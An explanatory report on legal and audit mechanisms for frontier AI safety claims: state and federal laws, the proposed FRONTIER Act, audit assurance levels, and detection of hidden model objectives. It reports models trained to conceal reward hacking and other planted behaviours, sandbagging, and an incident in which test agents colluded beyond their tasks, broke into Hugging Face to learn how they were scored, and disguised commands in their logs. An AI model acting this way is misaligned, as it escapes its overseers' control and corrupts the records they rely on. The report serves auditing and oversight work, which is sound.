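The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. The company also had to write to its customers and report to the FTC. It paid nothing, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. If Workado breaks the order, it faces a civil penalty of around $53,000 per violation.

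Neither authority had to decide how accurate a medical summary or an AI detector should be. Workado could lawfully have sold a tool with 53% accuracy if it had advertised 53%. The main strength of this approach is that it works without a pass mark, but that also means it doesn't penalise a developer that honestly advertises an 88. Like the state framework laws, consumer law gives companies an incentive to be vague. An investigator can check a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000, but would find it much harder to disprove that a model is "our most trustworthy yet". A duty to publish the results of a named test would force companies to give a specific figure, and the law against deception would then prohibit them from misstating it.

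### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, two members of Congress, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a federal bill that combines several of these duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9925, divides developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
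| Large | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a framework, and pay for an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The middle tier would include a well-funded start-up that has hardly sold anything, which the state laws miss because they look only at revenue.

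The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, describes any material deviations and assesses the internal controls. A developer that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. The US Attorney General, or a state Attorney General who has joined the scheme, can also ask a court for an injunction. A court could order a developer to stop offering the model that scored 88 until the developer complied with its own threshold of 90, which may worry a developer more than the fine.

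Two features of the bill would make it harder for developers to write vague frameworks. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. For very large developers, a licensed verification organisation would examine whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it.

The standard for adequacy is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits and sees a 2% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. If a second verifier puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails.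 Nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart with any confidence. The bill doesn't require this calculation, and a verifier might reasonably give extra weight to deaths or irreversible harm, but any method will need similar guesses. The definition also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one and still be acceptable.

### What happens if the verifier finds a framework inadequate

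The verifier must report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If a report finds a developer's precautions inadequate and recommends, for example, keeping the model off the market until it scores 90, the developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The verifier then has 7 days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

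Now suppose the developer answers that it will add some monitoring but release the model at 88 anyway, and the verifier's opinion is that this is inadequate. If the developer files everything on time and tells the truth, it is hard to find a violation. The penalties for very large developers apply when they fail to hire a verifier, refuse access, miss a report or misrepresent something. The list doesn't include being inadequate, or declining to follow a recommendation. (It also seems to contain a drafting error. It penalises violations of the subsection under which state Attorneys General join the scheme, which no developer could violate, and omits the next one, on keeping records.)

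The Under Secretary might be able to fill the gap, because the bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, and a developer's lawyers would argue that it concerns the verifier's mistakes. As written, the bill is stricter with a developer that files its paperwork a day late than with one that reports on time that its verifier considers its model too dangerous. If Congress wants an inadequate framework to be a breach, it would be safer to state that in the bill.

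The public summary of a negative report could still alarm customers and insurers, and someone later injured by the model would have a document showing that the company had been warned. The verifier also has reason to be frank, because its licence must be revoked if models it verified fall short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out.

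### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days, or less if the developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary decides the matter quickly. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. Within ten days the developer can apply for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding on the current facts. Courts can review final orders, but until one exists they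 can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These powers are broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a very harmful incident. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending, but the incident itself may be years away. A Secretary who wanted to stop a model with a poor alignment score might rely on that reading, and the developer would reply that it makes "imminent" meaningless.

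The same section makes these emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk. This benefits developers, because an order would come with written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued in its commentary on an earlier draft that it is a serious problem for the government to use powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process.

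### Where the bill stands, and the case for government review

The FRONTIER Act was not law in December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The July text would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte, a fellow sponsor, has not agreed to the changes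 and that Trahan may proceed without him.

In November, Obernolte said House Republicans still hoped to pass an AI bill introduced in the summer before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The provisions the newspaper describes, including $100 million a year for a federal testing centre, are closer to a draft he and Trahan released in June than to H.R. 9925. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate at a panel on 1 December both doubted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year.

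Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, said in June that voluntary assessments were insufficient given the dangers of frontier models and called for mandatory ones, according to *Rep. Gottheimer's Call for Mandatory AI Assessment Frameworks* (Miller, 2026). Lawmakers who agree with him mainly have to decide whether the government should examine the models itself or license private firms to do it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the June draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release. H.R. 9925 adds the emergency orders but still lets a developer release a model without anyone's approval.

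There is a good practical case for government review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. Government reviewers could also use classified information about weapons, which most private firms never see.

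However, a mandatory review doesn't always have a binding result. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, every developer must submit to a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator can't block the release. If the evaluator misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. If the law instead barred release until the agency had finished, understaffing would delay good models along with bad ones, and developers would press the agency to hurry.

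This table puts the routes side by side:

| Route | What is binding | Who can act | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Duty to publish a framework, and the promises in it | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, with an annual audit from 2028 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
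| EU AI Act | Process of evaluating and reducing risk; signatories of the Code set their own thresholds | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall |
| Federal contract under M-26-04 | Promise to follow two principles | The agency that bought the model | Termination and removal costs; possibly triple damages for fraud |
| Texas consumer law (Pieces) | Truth of an advertised figure | State Attorney General | $10,000 per violation |
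| FTC Act (Workado) | Evidence for an advertised figure | FTC | An order, then about $53,000 per violation of it |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Framework, audit and assessment; emergency orders | Attorneys General; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for breaking an emergency order |

### Should the law bind a score, a process or an outcome?

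No row of the table makes a pass mark set by a legislature binding. Many supporters of regulation think this is right. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers to judge each framework "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". He expects both the models and the best practices to change. A statute that named a 2026 benchmark would probably be out of date by 2028. A duty to follow a careful process would still apply, because the developer has to test, keep records, let an auditor see them and explain its decision, whichever tests are current. The duty is also enforceable now, because a regulator doesn't have to establish what alignment is to prove that a company deleted its transcripts.

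The objection is that a company can carry out every step and still release a model that scored 88. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, raised a related problem at the December panel. Keith reports that Schruers said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and which standards companies would have to meet. He was speaking for the industry and suggested using established standards bodies, but his point also supports those who want a binding score. A company that knows it needs 90 can plan for it, and its competitors face the same number. Officials can't fail a company they dislike at 93 or pass one they favor at 88. A score also works before anyone gets hurt. Its weakness is that it depends on the test, and a law that relied on a bad test would consistently enforce the wrong thing.

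Others would judge developers by results. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 in California, supports the FRONTIER Act because it sets adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk as the one public standard and leaves the methods to competing verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants those verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". This approach focuses on the harm society cares about rather than benchmark scores. A developer held accountable for harm will look for dangers that no test covers, and it can't satisfy the law by training its model to pass tests. The argument is strong for frequent and limited harms, such as disclosing patients' records.

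The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, since revoking a verifier's licence afterwards will help nobody. Ten years without a catastrophe could be the result of safe models, but also of dangerous models and good luck. The FRONTIER Act therefore has to require verifiers to forecast the outcome, which takes evaluations and judgment. Without agreed minimum results for those evaluations, each verification firm could interpret Fathom's single public standard differently, and a developer could look for the most optimistic firm.

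A regulator could reduce this problem without asking Congress to choose a benchmark. Under the July text, the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. The Under Secretary might require every framework to name the tests that a release depends on, the version of each test, the number of trials and the minimum score for release. The developer would still choose the minimum of 90, but it would have to choose one, and releasing the model at 88 would cost it up to $1 million a day. If developers chose 60 instead, the Under Secretary could try to set a floor, and could raise or replace it by regulation when the test became obsolete. A developer would probably challenge such a floor in court, because the bill lists the topics that frameworks must cover but does not mention a minimum score.

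## What an audit has to examine, and what it can detect

All of these duties depend on someone checking what the developer did. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model that scores below 90 on a test of 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios. The model's true score is 88, but the developer reports 91 and releases it. An auditor has a good chance of discovering this because the developer will have left records of the test. The auditor is much less likely to discover that the model also has a hidden objective if even the developer doesn't know about it.

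### Fixing the claim and the standard

The auditor first has to establish exactly what the developer claims, and published claims are often too vague to check. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and asked whether an outsider could validate them using only the information released with them. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest were not, mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders had no access to the setting in which the developer ran it. The sample is small and the criteria are Chaudhury's own, but Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, found a similar problem in 412 claims from model cards and HELM reports. Only 38.1% of those were well supported, and the share was lowest for safety claims, at 26.3%.

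An auditor with access to non-public information could check safeguards that companies don't disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their 2023 pledges, using only what they had disclosed. The average was 52% overall but 17% for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), where 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may protect their weights well without disclosing how.

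In the example, "our model scores 91" has to become something like "this version of the model, with the instructions and safeguards we sell it with, passed 910 of 1,000 scenarios from version 3 of the test, as marked by this judge". The auditor can then look for evidence against each part of the claim.

The auditor also needs a standard to apply. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to deal with the risks. The annual audit in Illinois is a compliance review, while the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would also examine adequacy.

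### Agreeing access

The developer will worry about leaks of trade secrets, and the auditor about seeing only what the developer wants to show. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements that other industries already use, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that penalise leaks. The developer should not watch the auditor's tests or train its models on them. Auditors should choose their own methods and be free to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. They should also write down their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the outcome.

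Some of an auditor's requests for access will be excessive, so the auditor and the developer need a quick way to settle disputes. But if the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw adverse conclusions, which they describe as established practice in financial auditing. An auditor should not confirm a developer's score if the developer withholds its test logs.

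### Reproducing the score

The auditor can re-mark a random sample of the developer's transcripts, which would expose a lenient judge, and can also rerun the test. If the auditor runs only 200 scenarios and the model passes 176, or 88%, the developer could plausibly blame bad luck, because a model with a true score of 91% would do that badly about 9% of the time. If the model passes 880 of 1,000, bad luck is a much less plausible explanation, because the same model would do that badly only about once in a thousand tests.

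Neither check reveals how the developer arrived at its 91. It may have run 1,034 scenarios and deleted 34 of the failures. The model passed 910, which is 88% of 1,034 but 91% of the remaining 1,000. The surviving transcripts are all genuine and correctly marked, so an auditor who re-marks them will confirm the 91. To find the deletion, the auditor needs a record that the testing team didn't prepare for the audit, such as the server's log of 1,034 sessions.

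### Unannounced tests, records and interviews

The auditor should also run tests that the developer has not seen. If the model scores 91 on a familiar test and 84 on a new one, the developer may have trained it on the familiar scenarios, or the new ones may be harder. To separate these explanations, the auditor can give both tests to an older model that could not have trained on either. If the older model scores about the same on both, the difference in difficulty is probably small. Even when the developer has not seen a test, the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

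Training and deployment records can show what the developer knew and when. Brundage and colleagues list release checklists, records of decisions, logs of concerns that staff raised with managers, and accounts of how the company used its computing power. The auditor also must confirm that the tested system is the one customers get.

Interviews help the auditor interpret these records. The tick beside "score at least 90" on a checklist might be dated two days before the test finished. An engineer may be able to explain whether the date is a typing error or staff routinely tick the box in advance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, because a written policy may not describe how the company actually makes decisions.

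### Grading the findings and reporting them

Brundage and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted auditing criteria detailed enough for frontier AI, so the parties need to agree beforehand on what makes a finding serious. One sensible test is whether the fault could have changed the result. The 34 deleted failures meet this test because they turned a fail into a pass. If a model with a true score of 96 lost 34 transcripts through a disk error, the result would stand and a note in the report would be enough. If the developer had deleted them deliberately, the finding would be serious even though the score was still 96, because the auditor could no longer trust anything else the developer supplied.

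The developer should see a draft and be able to correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. It might show, for example, that the 34 extra sessions were a rehearsal with an earlier version of the model. It must not be able to bargain over the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the developer's objections with the auditor's answers, and sending unresolved disputes to a procedure, such as arbitration, that doesn't delay the audit.

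The final report should set out the scope and anything the auditor left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them, and recommendations. Under the proposal, the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full report. The public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. If a failed score can lead to a sanction, the regulator should always get the full report, because it can't build a case on a summary.

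### Limited and reasonable assurance

In other industries, auditors and reviewers give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. With limited assurance, an auditor does a modest amount of work and reports finding no sign of a serious problem, as in "we found nothing to suggest that the score of 91 is wrong". Reasonable assurance takes more evidence and supports a positive statement that the claim is right, such as "in our opinion, the model scored 91 on this test". A hurried customer may read both as approval, but the auditor may have given limited assurance without opening the server log.

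Even reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee, because auditors examine samples and a determined company may deceive them. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so they want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds. The opinion covers only the claim being audited, so an auditor who confirms that a model scored 91 hasn't established that 91 is safe enough or that the test measures the right thing.

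### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to AI with four levels, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Glaring problems, but the auditor takes most company statements on trust | Already |
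| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and internal communications about safety | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
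| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and short-notice visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They recommend that audits of frontier AI start at AAL-1 or above, and that the few companies with the most advanced systems soon move up to AAL-2. The two higher levels were not yet feasible when they wrote, and the dates in the table assume that significant investment would begin soon. AAL-4 draws on arms control verification, where inspectors must assume that the other side may be cheating.

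At AAL-1, an auditor would probably miss the 34 deleted failures because it relies on the transcripts it receives. At AAL-2, it would sample the testing logs and rerun some of the tests itself, so it would have a fair chance of finding them. A law that penalises developers for a low score should therefore require at least AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would be a large expense for a start-up but a small one for a company that stands to lose $40 million in sales by launching late.

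### Why the audit covers the company as well as the model

An auditor can be right about the model it examined and still give customers a wrong impression of the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The company has other models. The one on sale scores 91, while an internal research model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions has never taken the test.
- The company changes the setup. The model stays the same, but a new tool or a looser filter alters what it does.
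- Safe parts combine badly. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when other software chains many of its actions together.
- Security is uneven. The public service is well protected, but thieves can reach the weights on a research server and run the model without its safeguards.

An audit of one model's score would catch none of these problems, so Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because a large training run uses a lot of computing power, even if nobody has told the auditor about it.

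A company-wide audit costs more and gives the company more to object to. It would be excessive for a narrow duty, such as one in a contract with the hospital group that covers one system in one setup. But a safety framework usually contains promises about how the company makes decisions, and an auditor can't check those by questioning the model.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In the steps so far, the auditor had a specific claim to check. Searching for misconduct that nobody has described is harder. Researchers study this kind of search by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Four teams investigated the model with a range of auditing tools, without being told the objective, and three identified it.

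This was encouraging because the model had been trained to resist discovery. But three successes in four attempts are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. People also cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer.

Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI investigators, but they still audited the same model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 versions of an open model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Another subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users raised specific laws.

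Half of the models learned their behaviour from fictional documents describing it, and half learned it from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues then used two methods to train all of them not to confess. The harsher one explicitly penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools:

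| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Ordinary chat and summaries of Petri sessions | 30.9% |
| Ordinary chat and a second AI that wrote varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat and a second AI that had the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Ordinary chat and a second AI that had the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

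The investigator's success rate varied widely around these averages. With the raw-text tool, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from conversations and had the harsher training, it averaged only 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor wouldn't know which of these groups a real model resembled.

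Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator worse. When it was given summaries of sessions from Petri, the automated audit tool that Anthropic uses, it found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 without them, because it spent its time on leads from the summaries instead of exploring for itself. The summaries did help it find a habit of deferring to users, which it caught in 41 runs, up from 17. Solanke concludes that auditing tools need to be tested too. A regulator could include a model with a known fault in each audit, without telling the auditor, and see whether the auditor finds the fault.

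### What each kind of access adds

An auditor with only query access can send prompts and read the answers. If the auditor records a model breaking a rule, that proves the model can break it, and repeated tests give an estimate of how often it does so under test conditions. The auditor cannot prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, for the reasons Seth and Sankarapu gave. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

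In AuditBench, tools that examine the model's internal activity had mixed results. The five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the harsher training against confessing. Some individual gains were much larger. In one of the easiest models, the investigator found the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. With two of the tools that don't use internal activity, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

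The best query tools in the study needed more than an ordinary chat window, because the investigator had to bypass the chat format or write the start of the model's answer. An auditor negotiating access should therefore ask for these functions specifically, which a developer would probably grant more readily than a copy of the weights. Tools that examine a model's internals can still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of these tools was too long and noisy for the investigator to use directly, but they think adapting the tools further would probably improve the investigator's results. They also cite evidence that comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) reveals the subject of that training better than questioning does. The auditor needs both the earlier and current versions of the model to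 make this comparison.

An auditor with access to training data and logs can examine the developer's conduct as well as the model. The auditor can check whether the test scenarios leaked into the training data, what behaviour the developer rewarded, how many tests it ran and which results it left out. This matters in a dispute over fault, because rewarding deception by accident is different from seeing the problem in the logs and releasing the model anyway. But records contain only what people or programs wrote down, and a company that intends to deceive may keep incriminating material elsewhere.

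### What the detection rates mean for a legal finding

The investigator made ten guesses per run, and a successful run could include nine false ones, so its 58% success rate doesn't measure how often its accusations are right. Every model in the study also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would accuse a model without one. Confessions are also unreliable evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to misconduct they didn't engage in.

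Finding nothing is also weak evidence that a model has nothing hidden. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor detects 58% of such behaviours and finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the auditor detects only 22%, the chance falls to about 8%. A court or licensing officer shouldn't treat such a result as proof that a model has no hidden objective.

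Repeating the search improves the odds of finding a behaviour. If an investigator has a 1 in 16 chance of finding it in each run, 16 independent runs will find it at least once about 64% of the time. But they will also produce 160 guesses, and someone has to work out which are true.

Checking a specific suspicion is much easier than coming up with it. Suppose an investigator suspects that a model flatters researchers from Anthropic. The auditor can write 200 mediocre research proposals and state in a random half of them that the author works there. If the model praises 90 of those 100 proposals and 30 of the others, luck is not a credible explanation. The developer can also run the same test. A regulator can base a case on the auditor's test and treat the search that raised the suspicion as a tip-off.

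The published rates may be too low for an audit of a current commercial model, because the investigator was a small model with a limited budget and stronger ones are now available. They may also be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than misconduct that develops gradually. Their main results also come from a single base model.

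### METR's investigation after the Hugging Face incident

After an incident, an investigator at least knows that something went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on beforehand. They cover the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and cooperation, any concealment, and whether the test itself had contributed to the incident.

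OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators, who also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of their assigned tasks were impossible, which had pushed them to look for ways to cheat. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside those tasks.

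About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. An audit limited to OpenAI's products would not have tested that model, which is a strong argument for auditing the whole company.

The investigation also shows that what an audit can detect depends heavily on who selects the records. At first OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of transcripts from agents that had used the message board. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Auditors could check a developer's test results in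 the same way, by picking entries from a server log and looking for the matching transcripts.

METR also had to consider whether the agents had falsified their own records. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no agent succeed in deleting messages or altering logs afterwards, but they couldn't rule it out. An AI auditor may therefore have to worry about falsification by the system it is auditing, as well as by managers, as in a financial audit.

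Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. They made errors, and one missed a large amount of data for some time. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have. It estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That amount alone is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

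This was a factual investigation rather than an audit against a standard, because METR did not examine whether OpenAI had broken any rule. The agreed scope also excluded three things a regulator would need to know when deciding on a sanction: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was and whether its planned repairs would be enough. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a full investigation that would also try to trace the misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would fix the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

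The investigators couldn't query the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. A regulator with the necessary powers could order a developer to preserve such a model and let investigators run it in isolation.

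OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also disclosed that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

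## Keeping the tested system and the system in use the same

An auditor can correctly confirm that a model scored 91, and the hospital group that buys it can still get a system whose behavior at work would score 84. The hospitals may be using a different system from the one the auditor tested, or the same model may behave better in tests than it does at work. Auditors have reasonably good ways to detect a changed system, but they are much worse at detecting a model that behaves better when tested.

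### What can change after the test

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last one. Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox so much less often than Mythos 5 that a buyer of the later model could have learned little from the earlier score. New versions also get worse in some ways. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. It was also slightly easier to steer into bad behavior with a harmful system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before users arrive.

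Outside testers sometimes get a version that is never released. thezvi points out that METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Testing the more capable version is a cautious way to measure dangerous abilities, but a binding score for conduct would need to come from tests of the final version.

Safety filters also affect which model answers a user. Help Net Security reports that when the filter on Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and that blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. A customer who buys one model may therefore get answers from three. In early testing, the filter blocked about 55% fewer requests than the one on Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says it is just as robust. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that developers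 also run some tests with the usual safeguards switched off to see how the model behaves without them. Those results describe a system that ordinary customers can't buy.

The hospital group can change the system too, for instance by rewriting the model's instructions, as Vishwarupe and colleagues did in their experiment. New tools also add new ways to fail: if the hospitals let the model send email, it can disclose a patient's record to someone outside the conversation, and a test of its chat answers would not have covered that.

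An AI system's behaviour can change even when the developer announces nothing. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when OpenAI replaced it with the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a single model.

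### When to test again

A regulator can't sensibly require a full test after every edit. A developer that adjusts its system prompt weekly would need 52 tests a year, and even a good model would fail some of them by chance. But if only a new model name triggers a test, the developer can change the prompt, filter and tools as it likes. A workable rule might look like this:

| What happened | What the developer must do |
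|---|---|
| New training, or a compressed copy of the model | Repeat the full test before release |
| New tool, wider permissions, or another model answering some requests | Repeat the parts of the test that the change could affect |
| Edited system prompt or filter | Run a short fixed test within days, and the full test if the score drops |
| Serious incident, or more misconduct in use than the test predicted | Repeat the full test, even if nobody can identify a change |
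| Six months without a full test | Repeat the full test |

The short test should compare the model with the last version that passed the full test, rather than with last week's version. Otherwise, ten edits that each lower the model's score by 0.4 points could take it from 92 to 88 without any one of them looking serious.

The rule also needs an exception for urgent repairs. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both models after noticing that they had become easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules). If a developer discovers such a weakness after release, it should be able to fix the filter the same day and test afterwards.

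All these triggers except the date and the incident depend on the developer declaring its changes. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on those declarations needs a way to check which model is running.

### Sealing the test in hardware

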